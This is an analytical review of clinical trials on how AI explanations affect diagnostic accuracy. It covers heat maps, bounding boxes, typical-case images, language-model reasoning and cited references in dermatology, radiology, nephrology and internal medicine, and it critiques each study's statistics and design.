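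A companion paper, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), reports how mentally demanding and stressful the clinicians found each kind of support. The table combines the two papers' estimates. Trust, mental demand and stress are average ratings on five-point scales.

| Support | Accuracy | Trust | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
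| Diagnosis alone | 73.6% | 3.03 | 1.71 | 1.07 |
| With probabilities | 74.1% | 2.98 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| With location | 66.3% | 3.09 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| With location and confidence areas | 66.8% | 2.89 | 1.61 | 1.29 |

Accuracy was significantly better with all four kinds of support than with no AI. But it was 7.8 points lower when the location was added to the probabilities, and both versions with a location did significantly worse than the diagnosis alone (p-values 0.005 and 0.009). This effect of adding a location is much larger than that of the heat map in the glioma study, and in the opposite direction.

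However, the explanations may not have caused the fall. Every clinician went through the conditions in the same order, so they always saw the locations after 30 other images and may have been tired by then. The dermatologists in the melanoma group's pilot study tired after 20. The drop of 7.8 points is also less than one image in ten, so accuracy could have fallen that much if the AI made one more mistake in the series with locations than in the series before it, or if those images were harder.

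Clinicians' average agreement with the AI hardly changed when the location first appeared (a rise of 0.035 on a five-step scale, p = 0.64), although accuracy fell sharply. The marks may have made clinicians worse at telling good advice from bad. Alternatively, the AI may have been wrong more often in that series, and the clinicians went along with it as before. Randomising the order, and showing different clinicians the same images with different support, would have separated these two explanations.

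The scoring adds some uncertainty. With AI support, the clinicians rated how far they agreed with the AI's diagnosis instead of choosing one directly. The researchers counted any rating above neutral as the AI's diagnosis and asked for the clinician's own only if the rating was below neutral. A clinician who agreed only slightly with the AI therefore received the same score as one who was certain.

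Trust did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support. It correlated so strongly with agreement (0.85) that clinicians may mostly have been reporting whether the AI had reached the same diagnosis as they had. Clinicians found the most detailed display significantly harder to understand than the diagnosis alone. They also rated the AI as less accurate when using it and spent about 50% longer on each image.

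The effect on workload was slight. Mental demand was slightly lower with each of the fuller displays than with the diagnosis alone, but never significantly. The companion paper's discussion describes the most detailed display as more demanding, but this is true only relative to the simpler location display. Stress rose significantly when the location was first added (p = 0.015), by the equivalent of 11 of the 28 clinicians moving up one step. The researchers made six comparisons of mental demand and stress, and this result would no longer be significant after a standard correction for that number.

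#### Confidence scores

Rezaeian and colleagues also compared predictions the AI gave a probability of at least 90% with those it gave a lower probability. When the probability was lower, clinicians sensibly trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide. According to the paper's abstract, high confidence scores "substantially increased trust" and led to over-reliance that reduced accuracy.

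The paper's figures give little support to either claim. The rise in trust was not significant (p-value 0.17). The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 points when the AI's confidence was high, which it calls significant (p-value 0.020), and by 8.7 points when confidence was low, which it calls not significant (p-value 0.675). It is hard to believe that a single analysis of the same clinicians would find only the much smaller fall significant, so the two p-values were probably swapped. If so, accuracy fell significantly only when the AI was unsure, most likely because the AI was more often wrong in those cases, and there is no evidence that clinicians relied too much on confident predictions.

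### Finding bleeding on a head CT

A trial on intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull, had a more favourable result. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, which was published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. A preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), had evidently presented the same trial earlier, as the participants, scans and conditions match.

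Gaube and colleagues' study has the strongest design of the three. Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised readers (physicians from other fields and medical trainees) read head CT scans from 50 patients and decided whether each showed a haemorrhage. They read every case three times in separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The researchers randomised the order, so practice and fatigue should not favour any condition. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

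Yesil's main result is an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). The odds of a correct diagnosis are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so a doctor who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4. Multiplying those odds by 1.84 gives about 7.4, which corresponds to being right 88% of the time.

But the ratio compares correct, annotated AI advice with no AI advice, so it cannot show what the annotations added, despite the article's title. It also leaves out cases where the AI was wrong.

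In the glioma study, on the scans that the AI graded correctly, the neurosurgeons gave 576 right answers and 94 wrong ones unaided, and 616 right and 54 wrong with the prediction and heat map. The odds ratio is 1.86, close to the 1.84 in the haemorrhage trial. With the prediction alone it was 1.72, so a ratio of 1.84 is compatible with an explanation that adds almost nothing, and on this figure the two studies do not conflict. The close match is partly luck, since the doctors and tasks were different and the glioma ratio is calculated from simple counts.

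Beyond the odds ratio, Gaube and colleagues report in the preprint that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed a haemorrhage. The reduction in under-reliance is presumably relative to the plain prediction, since doctors who received no advice could not under-rely on it. If so, the annotations helped doctors accept correct advice, which the glioma heat map hardly did.

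The tasks could plausibly explain such a difference. A small haemorrhage is easy to overlook, and a doctor who reads "haemorrhage" but cannot find one may well dismiss the prediction. A mark on the scan shows where to look again. The neurosurgeons could usually see the tumour already and had to decide how aggressive it was, which a coloured area did not help them do. The breast ultrasound task involved both finding and classifying tumours. A location can help to distinguish a tumour from healthy tissue, but not a benign tumour from a malignant one.

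There are other possible reasons. Three-fifths of the readers in the haemorrhage trial were not radiologists, and the non-radiologists in particular rated annotated advice as more useful than the plain prediction. Readers in that trial also saw the annotations together with the prediction, in a separate session, whereas the neurosurgeons saw the heat map only after answering twice.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance, but that depends partly on how often the AI was right. When the AI is right in four cases out of five, doctors have four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. The neurosurgeons in the glioma study rejected only 9% of the AI's correct grades and in the end agreed with 53% of its wrong ones, yet rejecting correct grades led to 58 errors and agreeing with wrong ones led to 47. With a less accurate AI,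 over-reliance would have caused more errors than under-reliance.

Annotations did not save a statistically significant amount of time. Even when the advice was correct, readers with annotated scans were only 1.8 seconds faster per case than readers without AI (p = 0.071). Yesil suggests that checking the marked areas used up whatever time the AI might have saved.

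## Physicians reading chest X-rays

On a chest X-ray, the ribs, heart and blood vessels overlap the lungs, so small findings are easy to miss. Several lung conditions also produce similar white shadows. Two experiments published in November 2024 tested AI explanations on physicians reading these images. One compared boxes drawn on the X-ray with pictures of typical cases, and the other compared heat maps with written text.

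### A box or a typical image

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and their colleagues ran the larger experiment from April to September 2022, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). The 220 participants, all practising in the United States, were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were residents.

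Each physician read eight X-rays, each with a short note on the patient's history. After examining an X-ray unaided, the physician saw advice from "ChestAId", supposedly an AI about as good as experts, and could accept, modify or reject it. ChestAId did not exist, and radiologists had prepared its advice and explanations, so the experiment tested explanations that a real system might not be able to match.

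The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one kind of explanation, local or global. A local explanation concerns the image being read, in this case a box around the region that supported the diagnosis. A global explanation describes how the AI works in general. Here it was a typical X-ray of the proposed diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar. This is a similar-case explanation with a single picture, which takes much less work to review than the 28 pictures that Tschandl and Rinner gave their readers.

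The advice was right for six of the eight X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random. ChestAId also stated its confidence, a random number between 65% and 94%, so higher confidence didn't mean the advice was more likely to be right. The researchers matched the explanations to the confidence, so that at 80% or above, the box was tighter and the typical image was a more classic example of the disease.

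| | Box (local) | Typical image (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on the advice when the AI was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on the advice when the AI was wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the AI was right, physicians with boxes were 7.5 percentage points more accurate (p < 0.001). When it was wrong, they were 2.5 points less accurate, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.39). Only a quarter of the readings came with wrong advice, so the second comparison is imprecise. The published standard errors of about one point are too small because the researchers calculated them as if each percentage were based on all 1,735 readings.

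The true loss on wrong advice could plausibly be as large as 10 points. Even then, boxes would give better overall accuracy than typical images if the AI is right more than 57% of the time.

Much of the benefit came from two of the eight X-rays. With correct advice, 64% of physicians shown a box diagnosed a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those shown a typical image. A rib fracture can be a faint line, and an image of another patient's fracture doesn't show which rib to look at. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. Without these two cases, the gap shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to 3.7.

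The AI's stated confidence also mattered. When the advice was right, internal and emergency medicine physicians did better with boxes only if the AI's confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. Prinster and Mahmood's team suggest that high-confidence boxes particularly swayed the non-radiologists, while radiologists distrusted typical images that came with low confidence. But the explanations changed along with the stated confidence, so the tighter boxes and more classic pictures could also explain the effect.

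The physicians did not seem to notice this. Their ratings of how useful the advice was and their confidence in their own diagnoses did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

### No condition without an explanation

The experiment compared two explanations with each other. Nobody saw ChestAId's diagnosis without an explanation, so the results cannot show whether either one was better or worse than no explanation.

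The boxes plausibly helped somewhat, since marks on the image helped non-radiologists in an earlier chest X-ray experiment, where advice was labelled as human or AI, when the advice was correct. But the typical images may also have distracted physicians from a correct diagnosis, which would have widened the gap.

The study also had no condition without AI. When the advice was wrong, physicians got only about a quarter of the cases right, which suggests severe over-reliance, though some of those X-rays may have been hard to diagnose. The physicians did not record a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so it is unknown how many of them changed a correct answer.

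### Measuring "simple trust"

Prinster and Mahmood's team also measured what they call simple trust, or how quickly a physician comes to agree with the AI. The score is the percentage by which the final diagnosis agrees with or departs from the advice, divided by the seconds spent on the advice. Quick agreement gives a high positive score, quick disagreement gives a strongly negative one, and a slow decision either way gives a score near zero.

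Simple trust, which the team describes as "reliance without verification," was higher with boxes than with typical images, whether the AI was right or wrong. The team warns that boxes may increase over-reliance. RSNA puts this warning first, saying that physicians may rely too much on AI that points to a specific area.

However, the score combines agreement and speed, which the study also measured separately. When the advice was wrong, physicians with boxes were not significantly less accurate, but they decided about four seconds sooner. Their higher score may therefore mostly reflect faster decisions rather than more mistakes.

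A physician who decides quickly may still have checked the image, because a box can make checking faster. A physician who looks at the marked rib and sees the fracture gets the same score as one who agrees just as quickly without looking. Telling them apart would require a record of where they looked, such as the eye-tracking data that Chanda's team collected from dermatologists.

### Written explanations and heat maps

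*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) included a condition with no explanation. The 85 participants ranged from medical students to radiology residents, mostly in the United Kingdom and Romania. The team wanted people who could read a chest X-ray but were not specialists, and screened candidates with a short quiz.

Each participant read 80 X-rays in four sets of 20. The AI's suggestion came alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. Kayser's team randomised the order of the sets for each participant and rotated the X-rays among the four conditions, so neither practice nor a run of hard images should have favoured any one condition. Participants who scored in the top 20% received double pay.

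The suggestions came from a real AI system, though participants believed they were using four different ones. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia or atelectasis, and the participant judged whether that finding was definitely present, maybe present or absent. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

The researchers made the heat maps with Grad-CAM. For the text explanations, they trained the AI on sentences from radiologists' reports that link a finding to the evidence for it, such as its location and size. The AI generated the text after it had predicted the finding, so the text was not a chain-of-thought explanation.

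Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants with text alone also agreed with the AI more often, in 67.3% of cases compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types.

An extra 3.5 points of agreement with no change in overall accuracy would mean that participants accepted equal numbers of additional right and wrong suggestions. Because fewer suggestions were wrong, accuracy would have fallen by about 6 points on those and risen by about 2.5 points on the right ones. If participants behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time instead of 70%, text explanations would put them between one and two points ahead in accuracy.

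On average, participants ranked the text first, the combination second, and heat maps last, slightly behind no explanation. They also guessed that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. The physicians and students surveyed by Wagner and Schlippe also disliked heat maps. They thought heat maps would slow diagnosis down compared with no explanation, and boxes would speed it up.

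Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study took 36.0 seconds to read an X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Text explanations added about seven seconds per X-ray but did not improve overall accuracy.

### When the explanation itself is right or wrong

Three radiologists rated how correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7. They judged its clinical content, such as whether a shadow it described was there, not whether it reflected the AI's computation. When the AI's finding was wrong, they judged how well the explanation picked out features that would be relevant to that finding. An explanation could therefore be rated correct and still support a false diagnosis.

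Kayser's team split the explanations at the midpoint of these ratings and named the four combinations.

| | AI's suggestion is wrong | AI's suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Less correct explanation | Revealing: its flaws can expose the error | Confusing: it undermines good advice |
| More correct explanation | Misleading: real features support a false finding | Convincing: it supports good advice |

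In one misleading case, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung). The radiologists had rated the explanations for this suggestion highly, and participants who saw them agreed with the AI more than those who saw only the suggestion. In a confusing case, the AI correctly identified aspiration (food or fluid entering the lungs), but poor explanations led participants to reject the diagnosis.

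In the revealing and convincing cases, accuracy with both text and a heat map was 7.1 points higher than with text alone, 4.5 points higher than with a heat map alone, and 6.3 points higher than with no explanation (4.3 in another passage of the paper). In the confusing and misleading cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and the combination lowered it by 3.9 (p = 0.06). The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so explanations made no significant difference overall.

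Text explanations alone did not help participants tell correct AI suggestions from wrong ones. When a wrong suggestion came with a more accurate text, participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with it than with no explanation. They also tended to accept correct suggestions that came with poor texts, whereas heat maps made them doubt such suggestions. Kayser's team suspect that fluent, assertive language makes an AI seem more trustworthy than it is.

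These results are less certain than the overall comparison because correct and incorrect explanations were not assigned at random. A clear case of pneumonia is easier for the AI to explain correctly and also easier for a doctor to diagnose. An X-ray with real features that resemble pneumonia can mislead a doctor even without an explanation. Some of the apparent effect of an explanation's correctness may therefore come from how hard the X-ray is to diagnose.

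After the researchers corrected for the many comparisons they ran, some effects were no longer significant, but the combination still helped in revealing and convincing cases. That benefit is hard to use in practice. A doctor who does not know whether the AI is right cannot tell a convincing explanation from a misleading one, since both describe the image accurately.

### When pointing at the image helps

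Prinster and Mahmood's boxes did not detectably protect physicians from wrong advice, whereas Kayser's heat maps sometimes showed that the advice was wrong. The difference may be due to how the two teams made their explanations. Kayser's AI produced its own heat maps, and its explanations were generally much less correct when its suggestion was wrong, so a map that made no sense was a useful warning. Participants who rightly rejected a suggestion found the heat map more useful the less correct it was.

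Radiologists drew ChestAId's boxes, presumably marking the most plausible place even when the diagnosis was wrong. The boxes' tightness depended on the stated confidence, which was random, so a loose box did not indicate an error. The physician could only look inside the box and judge whether the disease was there.

That check did not work well even where it should have been easiest. For one normal X-ray, the advice was a false diagnosis of pneumonia, and some physicians also saw a box marking an area of healthy lung. Only 6 of the 28 physicians who saw the box gave the correct diagnosis, compared with 11 of the 28 who instead saw a typical image of pneumonia. The sample is too small to show that the box did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

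An AI cannot mark a disease it overlooks. Kayser's experiment did not test this kind of error, because the AI always suggested a finding. ChestAId, however, classified one X-ray with a hiatus hernia as normal. Physicians found the hernia in 5 of 23 readings in the box group and 5 of 25 in the other group.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to contradict this. Five radiologists read the same 90 X-rays for signs of lung cancer in several sessions, with invented AI results. When the AI wrongly called a cancer normal, they missed 33.0% of the cancers in the session without boxes and 20.7% in the session with them (p = 0.04). Without AI, they missed 2.7%.

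But the boxes appeared only on X-rays that the AI called abnormal, so none of the cancers the AI missed had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for the rest. Practice may also explain the result, because the session with boxes always came last. The difference was also only two or three readings out of 20, from five radiologists who each read four cancer cases. Boxes could have exposed the AI's errors on healthy X-rays that it called abnormal, but they made no significant difference there. Radiologists ordered an unnecessary follow-up scan in 80.5% of these cases with boxes and 86.0% without.

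When the AI was right, the same radiologists recognised more cancers with boxes than without (p < 0.001). Prinster and Mahmood's result for the rib fracture and Gaube and colleagues' result for haemorrhage also show that a mark helps a reader confirm a correct finding that is hard to see.

Even this may not hold for every task or kind of mark. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's answer alone. But Kayser and colleagues cite an experiment by Jennifer Tang and colleagues in which location maps did not improve performance on a very similar task, finding lung nodules.

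## Radiologists using language-model explanations

In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, each text explanation justified one suggested finding, and doctors who read the explanations accepted more wrong suggestions. A general-purpose language model can generate any diagnosis from a case history and a scan, along with a long argument for it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether radiologists diagnose better when they are shown such an argument. They report that it raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, more than twice the gain in the eye-tracking study of melanoma.

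### Four ways of presenting a case

The 101 radiologists worked in the United States and averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a public quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had one or two CT or MRI images and about 55 words on the patient. The quiz is multiple-choice, but Spitzer's radiologists had to type in a diagnosis, as they would in practice.

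The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group had no AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, a language model that can also process images. For one of these groups, the researchers asked the model to diagnose the patient. For another, they asked it to list and explain five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. For the third, they asked it to diagnose the patient and explain step by step.

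| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Five ranked diagnoses | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| AI's own accuracy | | 75% | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

The chain-of-thought group was 7.2 points more accurate than the diagnosis-only group (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.040) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with ranked lists (3.2 to 16.3, p = 0.004). Over 20 cases, 7.2 points is about one and a half extra correct diagnoses. The interval runs from almost no extra correct diagnoses to nearly three, and is this wide because the groups had only 23 and 24 participants.

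The design avoids several problems of the earlier experiments. No radiologist saw a case twice, so practice cannot explain the difference, and each received the cases in random order. But 42 of the 156 people who agreed to take part did not finish. If one kind of advice made weaker or busier radiologists more likely to give up, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

The "diagnosis only" advice also included a short explanation. It averaged 63 words, and the example in Spitzer and colleagues' paper links the patient's blind, inflamed eye and widespread tumours before naming a diagnosis. The chain-of-thought advice averaged 189 words. The experiment therefore compared a long explanation with a very short one, so it may understate how much an explanation adds to a bare answer.

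The printed chain-of-thought example also gives the diagnosis before the reasons. Since the model writes its text in order, the reasons it wrote could not have led to the diagnosis. They repeat facts from the written case description, including its summary of the scans, so they gave the radiologist nothing new to look for in the image.

### Did the reasoning expose wrong advice?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians "identify and correct potential errors" in the model's predictions. LMU University Hospital, one of their institutions, likewise says in its announcement, *Medical diagnoses* (2026), that step-by-step explanations made radiologists more likely to recognise errors. Readers can check these claims against the trial's figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI.

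| Share of readings that followed the AI | Diagnosis only | Five ranked diagnoses (first on the list) | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

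Radiologists given chain-of-thought explanations followed wrong advice in 30.4% of readings. With the diagnosis only, they did so in 25.0% or 30.6% of readings, depending on the explanation, and 28.3% overall. The step-by-step reasoning therefore did not help them reject wrong advice. It looks protective only when compared with the ranked list, where radiologists followed wrong first choices in well over half of readings.

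When the advice was correct, the chain-of-thought group followed it in about 92% of readings, compared with 89% in the diagnosis-only group. In the melanoma studies, too, explanations mostly made doctors accept more good advice.

Mistakes in the model's reasoning were a poor sign that its diagnosis was wrong. With 23 radiologists reading each case, the published percentages fit only one split of the 16 correct chain-of-thought diagnoses: eight with correct explanations and eight with incorrect ones. All four wrong diagnoses also had incorrect explanations. A diagnosis with an incorrect explanation was therefore still twice as likely to be right as wrong. Radiologists hardly reacted to these mistakes, which was defensible given those odds.

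The ranked list did badly even though doctors routinely work with lists of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so readers stop searching for others. That may be part of the reason, but in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list, so the radiologists didn't need to search beyond it. The list's wrong answers also came from a different set of cases than the other groups' wrong answers, and some of them may have been more believable.

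Radiologists in all three AI groups found the advice about equally helpful, so their ratings again gave no hint of which format worked best.

### The groups received different diagnoses

The trial's main weakness is that the three prompts changed the diagnosis as well as the explanation. In the printed example, the patient has uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. The chain-of-thought text named metastatic melanoma of the eye, the short text mentioned a melanoma as a possible source of the tumours, and the list of five did not include melanoma. A radiologist who copied the AI's diagnosis without reading its reasons would have done well with one format and badly with another.

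The chain-of-thought advice was right in 16 of the 20 cases and the diagnosis-only advice in 15. Radiologists in these two groups were correct in about 90% of readings when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they were correct in at most a third, because a higher rate would have made them more accurate than the model, and they were not. One more case with right advice would therefore raise accuracy by roughly 3 to 4.5 points. That leaves about 3 or 4 points of the 7.2-point effect for the explanation, which is well within the trial's margin of error.

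Spitzer and colleagues regard the difference in the AI's accuracy as a realistic feature, because asking a model to reason step by step can make it more accurate. That is a fair point for a hospital choosing a prompt, but it doesn't concern how an explanation affects its reader. The evidence that the step-by-step prompt improved GPT-4 here is also very weak (p = 0.705). GPT-4's answers vary between runs at the setting the researchers used, so the diagnosis-only version might have been more accurate in another run.

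The first of two checks was a regression that estimated the effect of each format while controlling for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The chain-of-thought format kept its advantage over the diagnosis-only format (odds ratio about 1.66, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.49, p = 0.016).

The regression uses all the cases, but it relies on assumptions. It treats correct advice as equally valuable in every case, although it is worth much more in cases that most radiologists would otherwise miss. Adjusting for the explanation's correctness also probably makes chain-of-thought look better than it is. By the same arithmetic as before, the long texts were incorrect in 12 of the 20 cases and the short ones in 5. The adjustment in effect removes this disadvantage, but doctors who use a language model's explanations are also exposed to the mistakes in its reasoning. If the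 regression treated each radiologist's 20 readings as independent, the interval is also too narrow.

The second check needs fewer assumptions. Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three versions had a correct diagnosis and explanation, or all three had an incorrect one. Accuracy was then 77.6% without AI, apparently 89.6% with the diagnosis only, 94.0% with chain-of-thought and 95.8% with the ranked list. Chain-of-thought no longer had a significant advantage, and the ranked list, which was the worst format in the full trial, had the highest accuracy.

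The percentages are consistent with only eight remaining cases. Since radiologists with AI got nearly all of them right, these must have been almost entirely cases that the AI also got right. Such a small and easy set leaves little room for an explanation to help and has almost no AI errors for radiologists to catch. Accuracy was still 4.4 points higher with chain-of-thought than with the diagnosis alone, so this check is compatible with a real effect of a few points. But it is the fairest comparison in the paper, and it does not confirm the main result.

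A better experiment would have GPT-4 reach a diagnosis with step-by-step prompting, then show the diagnosis to two groups and the steps to only one of them.

### Unclear figures in the paper

Several published figures are hard to interpret. The sentence on the second check gives two different accuracies for the diagnosis-only group, 89.58% and 77.60%. The group without AI is also listed at 77.60%, so 89.58% is presumably the correct figure for the diagnosis-only group.

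A further analysis adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and familiarity with medical AI. The same numbers (7.0 points, interval −0.9 to 14.9, p = 0.081) appear twice in its results, once for the group without AI and once as the advantage of chain-of-thought over diagnosis only. They are probably the advantage of diagnosis only over no AI, because the three figures in that passage (15.1, 7.0 and 3.9) follow the same order as the original differences from no AI (12.2, 5.0 and 2.5). Chain-of-thought would then lead diagnosis only by 8.1 points, with no interval given. If the numbers do compare chain-of-thought with diagnosis only, the main finding is no longer significant after adjustment.

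When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers, the lead shrank to 2.5 points, again reported without an interval. This adjustment is also hard to interpret, because the long format is about three times as long as the short one, so removing the effect of length removes part of the format itself.

The article also dates the experiment to November and December 2025, which cannot be right. A March 2025 preprint by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*, had already reported the same number of assessments and the same results. The year is probably a misprint for 2024.

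### The model alone beat every group

Spitzer and colleagues note that GPT-4 alone outperformed all four groups of radiologists. The group shown chain-of-thought explanations would therefore have scored higher by accepting every GPT-4 diagnosis. If the explanations had let doctors tell GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones, this group should have outperformed it.

According to the reported percentages, radiologists rejected the AI's advice in 28 of the 368 readings where it was correct and in 64 of the 92 where it was wrong. They followed the wrong advice in the other 28. The group's accuracy was below the AI's 80%, so fewer than 28 of the 64 rejections of wrong advice can have led to the correct diagnosis. Radiologists often sensed that the AI was wrong, but then mostly made a different mistake. An explanation of the AI's diagnosis offers little help at that point, because it supports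 the answer the doctor has just rejected.

The comparison favours the model in some ways. Quiz cases come with a tidy summary and one right answer, and these cases were public, so they might have been in GPT-4's training data. The researchers tested for memorisation by giving GPT-4 the beginnings of the case descriptions. Its continuations hardly resembled the real text, so it probably had not memorised the descriptions, but it could still have learned some of the answers.

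### An AI that comments on disagreements

A step-by-step rationale supports one diagnosis, whatever the doctor thinks. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that compares its own assessment with the doctor's (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). It shows a table of the possible diagnoses, marks whether the doctor, the AI or both proposed each one, and comments on the evidence for and against each. The doctor can then discuss the case with it.

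Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven, chosen at random, saw the AI's assessment first, and the other 43 answered first and then consulted the AI. Average scores were 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, compared with 75% for doctors using only conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites.

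These gains of 9.9 and 6.8 points do not isolate the effect of explanation, because no group saw the AI's diagnoses without also having access to its commentary. The two AI groups differed in who went first.

The study also had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of doctors who then consulted the AI, so their improvement includes any benefit of thinking about the case again. Only two of the 19 points were for the final diagnosis, and many of the others rewarded findings for and against each possibility, which the AI's commentary supplied. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, scores rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12.

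The AI's second opinion was also less independent than Everett and colleagues intended. They had instructed it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but in a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen them. When the AI repeats the doctor's diagnoses, it has fewer disagreements to comment on.

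An earlier trial used the same cases with ordinary ChatGPT. Barney reports in *Surprise Findings About How AI Affects Doctor's Diagnoses* that the 50 doctors scored 76.3% with ChatGPT and 73.7% without it, while ChatGPT alone scored above 92%. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the collaborative design, since the underlying model performed about as well in both trials. But doctors in the earlier trial had to decide what to ask, and about a third had never used generative AI. In the later trial, doctors pasted in the whole case and automatically received a full answer, and only 8% were new to generative AI. So giving every doctor the AI's diagnosis may have mattered more than the commentary on it.

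Even so, the doctors did not beat the AI. The paper reports the AI's score as 87%, 89.5% (a median) or 90% in different places, and neither group of doctors differed significantly from the AI.

### Trials with newer models

GPT-4 is several generations behind the language models of late 2026. Newer models are right more often, which changes the balance between over-reliance and under-reliance. Many also reason before answering, whether or not the user asks to see the reasoning. Most trials with newer models so far leave out the comparison that Spitzer and colleagues attempted.

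In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. In 178 readings, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctor did not correct the answer in 93 of these, an under-reliance rate of 52%. A wrong suggestion led a doctor to change a right answer to a wrong one only once. A more persuasive explanation might have helped a great deal, since doctors left so much good advice unused, but the trial did not test this because it did not vary the explanation.

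A smaller study suggests that more persuasive explanations would also lead readers to accept more wrong diagnoses. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from GPT-5 or the older GPT-4o. When the model's rationale was of higher quality, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model misidentified a tumour of the lung's lining as a synovial sarcoma and gave a well-argued rationale, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

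As in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, the quality of the explanations did not vary at random, so differences between the cases may account for part of the effect.

Some language models support their answers with references, which a doctor can check more directly than a chain of reasoning. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this approach with 46 dermatology physicians, who answered multiple-choice questions on topics including diagnosis and treatment. After each answer, they saw the AI's choice and passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and judged whether the passages supported that choice. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI alone was right about 88% of the time on the questions that three physicians had rated.

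When the physician was wrong and the AI right, the physician switched in 76.9% of readings if at least one passage seemed supportive and in 34.0% if none did. When the physician was right and the AI wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 readings with apparent support, but in 23 of 25 without it. References thus seem to persuade physicians whether the AI is right or wrong, much as Song's rationales did. However, the physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, and a physician already convinced by the answer will probably find the passages more supportive. No group saw the answers without references, so we can't tell how much the references themselves contributed.

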